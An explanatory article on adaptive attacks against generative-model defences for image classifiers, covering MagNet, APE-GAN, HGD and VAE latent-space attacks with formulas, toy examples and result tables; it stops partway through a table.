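# Adaptive attacks on latent-space defences against adversarial examples

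## What is a latent-space defence, and what does an adaptive attacker know about it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. The input is usually an image, and a change too faint for a person to notice can make the classifier confidently label a cat as a truck when it had labelled the original correctly. Latent-space defences put a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic inputs, in front of the classifier or in place of it. The generative model rebuilds each input, replaces it with the nearest thing the model can produce, or measures how well the model can account for it, and the label depends on the result. The name comes from the latent code, a short internal description of the input that most of these defences use.

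An attacker who knows about such a defence can design an attack to bypass it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defender has fixed every detail, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the agreed limits. Most of the experiments use small images, chiefly from MNIST (28×28 greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

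### Budgets, robust accuracy and the standard attack

For an original input x with true label y, an attack adds a change δ. It succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y while the size of δ stays within a budget ε, which sets how slight the change must be. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ, or the square root of its summed squares. A common CIFAR-10 budget is ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so each of the 3,072 values may change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Changing every value by the maximum gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Some papers also normalise the ℓ2 norm by the number of pixels, so similar ℓ2 budgets in two papers can allow changes of quite different sizes.

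In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such budgets a highly limited picture of real threats, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. Nobody can check every possible change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still labelled correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may cause more errors. In their study, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy.

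The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness testing. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the output f(x) is far from the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes a small step α in that direction, and Π then moves the result back inside the budget. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually repeats the run from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone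 would do much better.

That conjecture depends on gradients that can guide PGD to adversarial examples. A defence can make the gradients missing, wrong, random or numerically useless, and PGD then fails even though just as many adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this effect obfuscated gradients.

### Encoders, generators and three families of defence

A latent code z is a list of k numbers, with k usually far smaller than the number of pixel values. An encoder E maps an input to a code, and a generator G (also called a decoder) maps a code to an image-like output. An autoencoder combines the two, trained so that G(E(x)) is close to x. The prior is the distribution over codes that the model assumes, often a plain Gaussian. Running a code drawn from the prior through G produces a new image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a training penalty that keeps the encoder's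 codes close to the prior. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder; its generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The range of G is the set of all its possible outputs.

The oldest family reconstructs the input and then classifies the reconstruction. In *MagNet* (2017), Meng and Chen train autoencoders on clean images only. If the reconstruction error ‖x − G(E(x))‖ exceeds a threshold, MagNet rejects the input; otherwise it passes the reconstruction to the unmodified classifier. A more recent variant comes from Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*. Their generators have several codes, from coarse to fine, and the defence replaces each encoded code with a blend:

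zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) · zᵢ(encoded) + αᵢ · zᵢ(freshly drawn from the prior)

When αᵢ is near 0 for the coarse codes and near 1 for the fine ones, the image keeps its overall shape while the model redraws the detail, where a faint adversarial change presumably sits. Diffusion purifiers also broadly belong to this group, though they work on pixels, adding noise to an image and then removing it in many small steps.

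A second approach drops the encoder and searches. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, look for the code

ẑ = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

by running a fixed number of gradient-descent steps from several random starting codes, and then classify G(ẑ). They expected the search loop to make gradient-based attacks hard to carry out. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, search without any latent code. Their generative model, a PixelCNN, assigns a probability to every image, and the defence looks for a more probable image within a small ℓ∞ distance of the input. The radius is a compromise: too large and the picture may change its meaning, too small and the adversarial change survives. The word "prior" stretches to cover such a model, since it too encodes what natural inputs look like.

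The remaining family does without a separate classifier. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) describes a generator G(z, c) that takes a class c as well as a code. For each class the method finds the closest image the generator can make, and it answers with the class that comes closest:

label = argmin over c of ( min over z of ‖G(z, c) − x‖ )

In the other two families, the original classifier still makes the decision and is still vulnerable, so the defence has to keep adversarial inputs from reaching it.

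### The manifold argument

The case for all three relies on a common speculation, cited by Meng and Chen, that the data for a task lie near a manifold, a thin and possibly curved set of far lower dimension than the space around it. Training teaches a classifier how to treat inputs on this set and almost nothing about inputs elsewhere. If adversarial changes mostly push an input off the set, moving it back to the nearest point on the set should undo them.

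There is decent evidence that the set of natural images is thin. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in roughly 20 dimensions out of 3,072. If the set were flat, exact projection onto it would remove all but about 8% of the length of a random change. An attacker does not choose changes at random, but has a great many directions off the set to choose from. As for whether adversarial images leave the set, Song and colleagues found that their PixelCNN typically gave them a probability several orders of magnitude below that of natural images, without any information about the attacks or the classifier. They also found that random noise lowers the probability without doing similar harm to accuracy. This suggests that a change that leaves the set fools a classifier only if it is in a direction that the classifier handles badly.

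A two-dimensional example shows the argument at its best. Let all natural inputs lie on the horizontal axis, so that x2 = 0, and let the true class be the sign of x1. Suppose that training has produced the classifier sign(x1 + 5·x2). On natural data the second term vanishes and the classifier is always right, so no quantity of clean test data would expose the flaw. Now take the input (1, 0). The classifier's boundary is the line x1 + 5·x2 = 0, and its distance from the input is

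1 / √(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.196.

The attacker gets there by moving to about (0.96, −0.19), almost straight off the axis.

A defence can place an exact projection in front of the classifier, sending (x1, x2) to (x1, 0). The projection moves the attacked point to (0.96, 0), which the classifier labels correctly. The classifier is unchanged, but the combined system computes sign(x1). The attacker must now move the input a distance of 1, five times as far as before, which takes it to the boundary between the true classes.

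Real defences get the same benefit only if several things hold together:

1. Natural inputs lie on the generator's range or very near it. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that a GAN's average distance from real data shrinks to zero, but it assumes networks of sufficient capacity and training that converges to the true distribution.
2. The range contains little else. In particular, it holds no outputs close to natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
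3. The true classes lie further apart along the set than the attacker's budget reaches.
4. The reconstruction or search returns something close to the nearest point on the range, for attacked inputs as well as clean ones.
5. The classifier is right about the points it then receives. (A defence that classifies by best fit needs the matching condition, that the correct class's generator always comes closest.)

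Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, turn part of this list into an inequality. They consider a defence, Invert and Classify, which searches for G(z) and rejects any input further than η from the image the search returns. Suppose that a natural input x and its attacked version x′ both pass this test, with outputs G(z) and G(z′), and that x′ is within ε of x. Going from G(z) to x, on to x′ and then to G(z′) gives

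‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε.

If the classifier never changes its answer between two generated images that close together, no attack within the budget can work, even when the search fails to return the nearest point. This condition cannot hold over the generator's whole range, because a continuous generator that produces both 3s and 8s also produces a chain of images in between, and the classifier must switch somewhere along it. A defender can still hope that such switches stay away from natural inputs. The inequality also implies that the worse the generator fits real data, the larger η has to be, and the more pairs of images the classifier must treat alike.

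Meng and Chen acknowledged their assumptions, writing that their good results might mean only that attacks at the time were too weak.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the changes they may make and what they know. The attacker usually wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack) but sometimes wants a particular one (a targeted attack). Evaluations of these defences differ most in what the attacker knows.

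| Attacker | Classifier's weights | Kind of defence | Defence's weights | Random numbers drawn at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Black-box | Unknown, but the attacker can often send queries | Sometimes known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grey-box | Known | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Only their distribution |

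A black-box attacker commonly trains a substitute model on the target's answers to queries, then attacks the substitute and uses the resulting adversarial examples on the target, since such examples often transfer between models. A grey-box attacker can do much the same with a copy of the defence they build themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) calls the oblivious, grey-box and white-box attackers zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge adversaries.

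Papers do not use these terms consistently, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) treats "black-box" as a synonym for oblivious. *PixelDefend* uses "white-box" to mean access to the classifier's weights and does not mention the purifier's weights. In *PurSAMERE* (2026), the grey-box attacker has access to the classifier but not the purification process, while the white-box attacker has access to even the random seed. Samangouei and colleagues also list an attacker who knows the seed, but as a level above the ordinary white-box attacker.

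Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the long-standing assumption in security engineering that the attacker knows the system. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Fresh random numbers for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum, not as evidence that a defence will withstand later attacks.

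An oblivious test can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports results for JPEG compression as a cleaning step on 60 web-shop pages of the kind an AI agent reads. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression (the paper calls this "grey-box") and 8.3% against one who attacked through it. Although JPEG compression is not a generative model, testing a generative purifier with attacks computed on the bare classifier can overstate its robustness in the same way.

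Randomness does hamper a white-box attacker who uses PGD naively, because a gradient computed for one random draw may not suit the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised for a different problem. They wanted physical objects that fool a classifier from any viewpoint, and their 3D-printed turtle came out as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The method optimises the average over random transformations T instead of a single one. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, sampling is enough:

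∇ₓ E[ f(T(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(Tᵢ(x)), with k independent draws T₁, …, Tₖ.

Against a random purifier, T is one complete run of the purifier. The attacker runs it k times on the current image, averages the results, takes one PGD step and repeats. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, argue that this loop must include the entire purifier, because an attack on the classifier alone tests an incomplete threat model. If a step has no usable derivative, the attacker can run the real step forward and use a differentiable approximation of it to compute gradients, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

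### Two places to aim

An informed attacker can target the map into the latent space or the set of outputs that the prior and generator allow. Small changes to the two-dimensional example illustrate both attacks.

The exact projection could be replaced with an autoencoder whose encoder computes z = x1 + 3·x2 and whose generator outputs (z, 0). This autoencoder reconstructs every natural input perfectly, so training on clean data would not correct it. But the combined system now computes sign(x1 + 3·x2), so an attacker at (1, 0) needs a change of only 1/√10, about 0.316, instead of 1. The generator's output still lies on the axis, and after the attack it is a natural point from the wrong class.

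The defence can also fail when the projection is exact but the generator's range is slightly too wide. Suppose the range is a strip reaching 0.2 above and below the axis. The original attack, at about (0.96, −0.19), falls inside the strip, so projection does not move it, and the required change drops back to 0.196, the same as with no defence. Narrowing the strip would help in this example, but real data do not lie on a perfect line, and a range that is too narrow distorts or rejects natural inputs.

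Learned models of natural images can have such gaps too. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) re-examines a defence that uses a PixelCNN to flag improbable images. With the threshold set to misflag 1% of natural images, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker with access to the PixelCNN then searched for misclassified images that the model rated as probable, and found some that it rated as more likely than the natural originals. Detection fell to 0% at the same threshold.

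## Can an attacker defeat an autoencoder by optimising through it?

An autoencoder is made of differentiable layers, like the classifier behind it, so an attacker who has the weights of both can run PGD through the pair as if they were one network. Meng and Chen attacked their own defence, MagNet, this way in a white-box test, and every adversarial example fooled the reconstruction step. They responded by keeping the autoencoder's weights secret, and most of the dispute over MagNet is about how much protection this secrecy provides.

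### How MagNet works

MagNet's basic detector rejects an input x if the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖ of its autoencoder AE exceeds a threshold τ. Meng and Chen set τ on clean validation images, allowing a false alarm rate of 0.1% per detector on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

A faint adversarial change may leave the reconstruction error looking normal, so the CIFAR-10 version adds two detectors that consult the classifier. Let f(x) be the probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. For a natural image, f(x) and f(AE(x)) should nearly agree. For an adversarial one they often disagree, because rebuilding the image disturbs whatever fooled the classifier. The detectors measure the disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

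JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A very confident classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class both times, which hides the disagreement. MagNet therefore divides the classifier's raw scores, called logits, by 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

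Meng and Chen use the name "reformer" for the autoencoder that rebuilds accepted inputs. The detectors are meant to catch large changes, and the reformer is meant to correct small ones.

Finally, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders together, penalising similarity between them, and picked one at random as the reformer for each test. They claimed protection against a grey-box attacker, whom they defined as knowing everything about MagNet except the autoencoders' weights, including its training data and procedure. The claim assumes that this attacker cannot predict which autoencoder will be used and cannot feasibly fool all eight at once.

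When attacks were computed on the undefended classifier, MagNet rejected or correctly labelled over 99% of adversarial examples from nine of ten attacks on MNIST. Meng and Chen call this setting black-box, but it is the oblivious case. On CIFAR-10, MagNet rejected or correctly labelled between 76% and 100%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%. In the grey-box test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 81%.

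That last number is less impressive than it looks, because each attack targeted only one of the eight autoencoders. Accuracy was about 0% when MagNet picked the same one and above 90% when it picked another, so a random pick gives roughly 7/8 × 92.5% ≈ 81%. The test mostly measures how often an attacker who targets a single autoencoder guesses wrong. Meng and Chen also used the C&W attack at its lowest confidence setting. This strong method, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. At the lowest setting, it stops as soon as the label flips, and such examples transfer poorly to other models.

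### Optimising through the defence

An encoder E, a generator G and a classifier f in sequence form one deeper network, f(G(E(x))). The chain rule gives the gradient of its loss:

∇ₓL = J_Eᵀ · J_Gᵀ · ∇L

J_E and J_G are the matrices of partial derivatives of the encoder and the generator, and ∇L on the right is the gradient at the classifier's input. The software that trains autoencoders computes these products routinely, so the attacker needs no new technique.

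The chain rule lets an attacker search for adversarial examples through a defence, but it doesn't guarantee that any exist. The exact projection in the earlier two-dimensional example is also differentiable, yet it removed the classifier's flaw. Whether practical defences do the same has to be tested, and Carlini and Wagner tested two simple ones in their 2017 study of ten detectors. The first blurs each image by averaging 3×3 blocks, which is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer. It did not increase the average size of the change an attacker needed. The second uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which MNIST images vary most, then maps the result back to an image. This is an exact projection onto a flat set, in effect a linear autoencoder. A convolutional classifier trained on the projected images was no more robust than an unprotected one, so there must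 be many adversarial changes within the directions that natural digits use.

A detector requires a second term in the attacker's objective. For one autoencoder and a chosen wrong class t, the attacker solves

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_class(x′) + d · ℓ_det(x′)

ℓ_class(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(AE(x′))ᵢ − Z(AE(x′))ₜ , −κ )

ℓ_det(x′) = max( ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖ − τ , 0 )

Z gives the classifier's logits. The class term keeps falling until the logit for class t exceeds every other logit by the margin κ, the confidence setting mentioned above. The detector term is zero for any reconstruction error below the threshold, so the attacker does not optimise for a better reconstruction than the detector requires. A binary search sets the weights c and d. The divergence detectors are also differentiable and take a term of the same form.

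The two-dimensional example shows how much a detector can help. The flawed autoencoder maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + 3·x2, 0), and an attacker starting at (1, 0) needed a change of 0.316 to defeat it, ending at (0.9, −0.3). The reconstruction error there is √10 × 0.3 ≈ 0.95, so a detector with threshold τ = 0.5 would reject the input. The attacker can instead hold x2 at −0.158, where the error is exactly 0.5, and move x1 down to 0.474. This takes a change of 0.549, which is larger than before but well short of the 1 needed against a true projection onto the x1-axis. Lowering τ towards zwould raise the required change towards 1, but real autoencoders never rebuild natural images perfectly, so a very low threshold would reject those too.

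None of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study was a trained autoencoder, but the same approach defeated all of them. Against a white-box attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers believed even against an attacker who ignored the detector, which directly refutes the original claims about them. The remaining loss of robustness comes from giving the attacker more knowledge.

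The choice of loss greatly affected how strong a detector appeared. The most resistant detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random units switched off (dropout) and flagged inputs on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first used a loss that combined the classifier and the detector in one function, and the detector caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. They then fixed several random versions of the network and summed the misclassification losses over all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, though on CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as for an undefended network.

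### The attacks on MagNet and APE-GAN

Summing losses in the same way also defeats MagNet's random choice of autoencoder. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) followed the grey-box rules and trained 32 autoencoders. They summed the class and detector loss terms over all 32 and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each attack. To help the images transfer, they required a confidence margin of κ = 1 and set their local detectors to reject 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for the real detectors. They then tested the images on a MagNet built from 16 different autoencoders. This is effectively EOT with the autoencoder as the random draw. An image that fools 32 autoencoders by a margin will probably fool another one trained for the same task on the same data.

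In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, which Shen, Jin and colleagues had proposed in *APE-GAN* (2017) to clean images before classification. Its generator, G, takes an image as input instead of a random code. It is trained on adversarial examples like an ordinary GAN, with an extra reward for output close to the clean original. All the training examples came from the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack that takes a single gradient step. Shen and colleagues reported that APE-GAN cut the error rate under the C&W ℓ2 attack from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner changed only the attack's loss, replacing Z(x′) with Z(G(x′)) so that the gradient ran through the generator.

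| Defence | Data | Attack success | Mean ℓ2 change, undefended | Mean ℓ2 change, defended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

The averages cover 1,000 test images. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error. The percentage increases, some of them sizeable, start from very small changes. An ℓ2 change of 0.45 is about a quarter of the maximum ℓ2 length that the common CIFAR-10 budget of ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 allows.

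This result refutes MagNet's defence, including its assumption that nobody can feasibly fool all the candidate autoencoders at once. The attacker knew only what Meng and Chen's grey-box model permits, and the attack still almost always worked with the detectors switched on. Two details weaken the result slightly. The released MagNet code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it from the description. They also do not say whether the autoencoders they attacked had been trained with the penalty for resembling one another. A more varied set might have made the attack harder to transfer, but it would have to reduce the 99–100% success rate substantially for the defence to hold.

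APE-GAN is a less clear case. Shen and colleagues said it resisted white-box attacks, but they defined these as attacks by someone with complete access to the target model, meaning the classifier alone. Their error rates still hold against that attacker. Carlini and Wagner's attacker also has the generator's weights, which is a stronger threat model but the one most readers would have taken "white-box" to mean.

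The failure of APE-GAN is also evidence against the idea that reconstruction moves an input back towards its clean version. On average, the reconstructions of attacked images were about a third further from the originals than the attacked images were (5.8 against 4.3). Reconstruction also made faint lines added by the attack more pronounced.

### Fooling MagNet without knowing about it

The grey-box attack left open whether MagNet at least stops attackers who have never heard of it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* reports that it often does not. The attack, called EAD, runs on the bare classifier and adds an ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, to the C&W objective:

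minimise over x′: c · ℓ(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁

Here ℓ is the misclassification loss on the undefended classifier. After each gradient step, EAD restores the original value of any pixel that has changed by β or less and shrinks the remaining changes by β. This leaves a sparse set of sharper changes. At the best settings, about 90% of EAD examples evaded MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the C&W attack.

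EAD's successful changes were larger than C&W's in ℓ2 terms, about 2.8 against 1.5 on MNIST. Size alone does not explain EAD's higher success rate, because when the experimenters enlarged the C&W changes by raising the examples' confidence, no more than 10% got through on MNIST. Adding divergence detectors to the MNIST version reduced EAD's best success rate to 56%. Giving the autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of 3 raised EAD's success rate to 94% on both datasets, perhaps because an autoencoder that copies images more faithfully also copies more of the attack.

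Meng and Chen had tested ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and conjectured that their results would probably generalise to other attacks. The ℓ1 result refutes that conjecture, even though the attacker was weaker than the one they had set out to stop. The MNIST results are more convincing than the CIFAR-10 results. The experimenters could not reproduce MagNet's published performance, even with advice from Meng, and their CIFAR-10 copy let through 52% of C&W examples, whereas Meng and Chen had reported accuracy above 80% at every confidence level. Some of EAD's success on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to a poor copy of MagNet.

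### A denoiser trained on the classifier's own features

The High-level representation Guided Denoiser (HGD) addresses a real weakness of pixel-by-pixel reconstruction. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained one denoiser to match clean images pixel by pixel. It removed part of the adversarial change, but what remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier and usually still flipped the label. HGD keeps the same denoising network D and changes the training loss to

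‖f_l(D(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where f_l is the output of a late layer of the classifier. The denoiser is now free to leave noise in the picture, or even to add some, as long as the classifier's internal response matches its response to the clean image.

On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, HGD raised accuracy at ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255 from 14.5% to 75.2%, almost the same as on clean images. A version of HGD also came first among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's abstract claims greater robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, but a footnote says the "white-box" attacks should be called oblivious.

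The denoiser's protection disappears when the attacker computes gradients through it. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) applied unmodified PGD to the whole system and cut accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at the same budget of 4/255. Every targeted attack succeeded. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* reports 0% at half that budget. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019) tested HGD on small images in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, which proposes training the autoencoder against attacks of this kind. White-box PGD left HGD with 1.3% accuracy on MNIST and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 1.6% and 10.4% that the classifiers scored with no defence.

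These results use a stronger threat model than the one Liao and colleagues tested, so they leave the competition result intact. *Adversarial Risk* counts HGD as real progress against black-box attacks. Athalye and Carlini argue that security against an oblivious attacker is of no practical use, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. That seems right for a deployed system, where the existence of a denoiser is hard to keep secret for long. But their argument is a judgement about which attackers matter, and it does not show that the original measurements were wrong.

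Some recent work still does not make this distinction. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes HGD as robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. Researchers also still publish new autoencoder defences without testing them against adaptive attacks. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) tests a single-layer autoencoder against one kind of synthetic noise and states that it did not address attackers who know about the autoencoder.

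### Raising the error instead of hiding it

Reconstruction error is now also used to detect AI-generated images. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which tends to rebuild the generator's own pictures more accurately than real photographs, so a low error suggests a fake. An attacker therefore tries to raise the error, the reverse of the attack on MagNet. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, did this with 20 steps of PGD through the autoencoder, maximising the perceptual distance between each fake image and its reconstruction. Although the attack was not tailored to any one detector, the same altered images substantially weakened all three that they tested. The attacker needs only the autoencoder of the generator that made the picture, which anyone running an open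 model already has. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) describes a white-box attack on detectors that add a trained classifier, using gradients through the reconstruction and the classifier together.

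## How small a change to an input can move its latent code?

The attacks on MagNet and APE-GAN followed gradients all the way to the classifier's output. An attacker can also target only the encoder, by looking for a small change to the image that moves its latent code a long way. If the code of a handwritten 3 ends up among the codes of 8s, the generator produces an 8, and even a perfect classifier gives the wrong label. Most research on this attack concerns variational autoencoders (VAEs).

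### Three attacks on a VAE

For each image x, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every dimension of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution over codes, q(z|x), and the generator decodes a sample from it. Training maximises

E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z|x).

Here p(x|z) is the probability the generator assigns to the image x given the code z, so the first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term is the penalty that keeps the codes close to the prior p(z). Training averages both terms over natural images, so the objective doesn't directly limit how the encoder encodes an altered image.

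Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, compared three attacks on VAEs and on VAE-GANs, which add a GAN's second network to sharpen the reconstructions. Each attack looks for an image x* that stays close to the original x while lowering a loss ℓ:

minimise over x*: λ · ‖x* − x‖₂ + ℓ(x*)

- The classifier attack trains a new classifier on latent codes and uses its loss for a chosen wrong class.
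- The reconstruction-matching attack picks a target image xₜ from another class. It adapts the VAE's own loss so that the reconstruction of x* has to resemble the reconstruction of xₜ.
- The latent-matching attack ignores the generator and uses ℓ(x*) = ‖E(x*) − E(xₜ)‖₂, the distance between the two codes.

| Attack | Mean ℓ2 change, MNIST | Mean ℓ2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images, MNIST |
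|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 |
| Reconstruction-matching | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 |
| Latent-matching | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 |

Kos and colleagues conclude that latent matching consistently gave the best results, but their evidence is more mixed. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, about 85 of 100 latent-matching attacks produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 of 100 for reconstruction matching. They found no setting that made the classifier attack work on SVHN. On MNIST, latent matching and reconstruction matching did about equally well. (For one set of targets, their published success rates agree to two decimal places for every pair of digits. Two different losses are unlikely to produce that, so one table may be an accidental copy of the other.) On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, reconstruction matching did slightly better, with smaller changes to the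 input.

Where latent matching worked better, much of its advantage came from its target, E(xₜ), which is the code of a real image and so is known to decode well. An attack on a classifier of codes can instead reach a code that the classifier labels confidently but that is far from the code of any natural image, and the generator decodes such codes badly. Latent matching also takes little compute, because the attacker never has to run the generator. Up to a constant, the gradient of the squared distance is J_Eᵀ · (E(x*) − E(xₜ)), which involves only the encoder.

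On MNIST, the classifier attack cut the classifier's accuracy on attacked codes to 2% or less for every target digit, even though many of the reconstructions did not look like the target. None of the attacks aimed at the digit 4 produced a reconstruction that the classifier recognised as a 4. A defence that classifies the code directly would fail against such an attack, even when the reconstruction looks wrong and might have revealed the attack.

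Random noise of the same size did not noticeably change the reconstructions, so testing an autoencoder with noise reveals little about how well it resists attack. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites these attacks as a warning against naively favouring generative models as defences.

### An encoder that passes every clean test

In the earlier two-dimensional example, natural inputs lie on the horizontal axis and the true class is the sign of x1. The example included a fragile encoder that reconstructed natural inputs perfectly. Suppose the encoder gives x2 a weight of 4, so that z = x1 + 4·x2, and the decoder again outputs (z, 0).

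An attacker starting at (1, 0) needs to bring z down to 0. The shortest way there has length

1 / √(1² + 4²) ≈ 0.243

and leads to about (0.94, −0.24). Any further step in the same direction flips the class, whereas an exact projection would require a change of 1.

The number 4 is arbitrary. An encoder z = x1 + a·x2 reconstructs clean data perfectly for any value of a, but the change needed to fool it is 1/√(1 + a²), which is 0.025 when a = 40. Low reconstruction error on clean data is therefore no evidence of robustness.

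Latent matching does even more damage here. To copy the code of the natural point (−1, 0), the attacker moves from (1, 0) to about (0.88, −0.47), a change of 0.485. The code is then exactly −1 and the output exactly (−1, 0), the same as for a natural input of the other class, so a defence that purifies only the code would leave it unchanged. A defence that cleans up image embeddings would face the same problem, for example with CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. Such cleaning can help only if the attack produces an unnatural embedding or the defence uses the image itself.

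### Measuring resistance with a distortion curve

An attack on an autoencoder can partly succeed, whereas an attack on a classifier either changes the label or does not. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, therefore ran the attack on each pair of original and target images with 51 different penalties on the size of the change. They plotted the resulting trade-off with the change to the input on the horizontal axis and the remaining distance from the output to the target on the vertical axis.

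They scaled both axes from 0 to 1. A horizontal value of 1 is the distance from the original image to the target, so a change of that size could turn one into the other. A vertical value of 1 means the output is no closer to the target than before the attack, and 0 means it is as close as the model's own reconstruction of the target. The score is the area under the curve. A fragile model's curve drops quickly and leaves a small area, while a score near 1 means the attack brought the output almost no closer to the target.

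The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. DRAW is a recurrent VAE that builds an image over several steps, optionally using attention to select a part of it to work on.

| Model | Latent-matching attack | Output-matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
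| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

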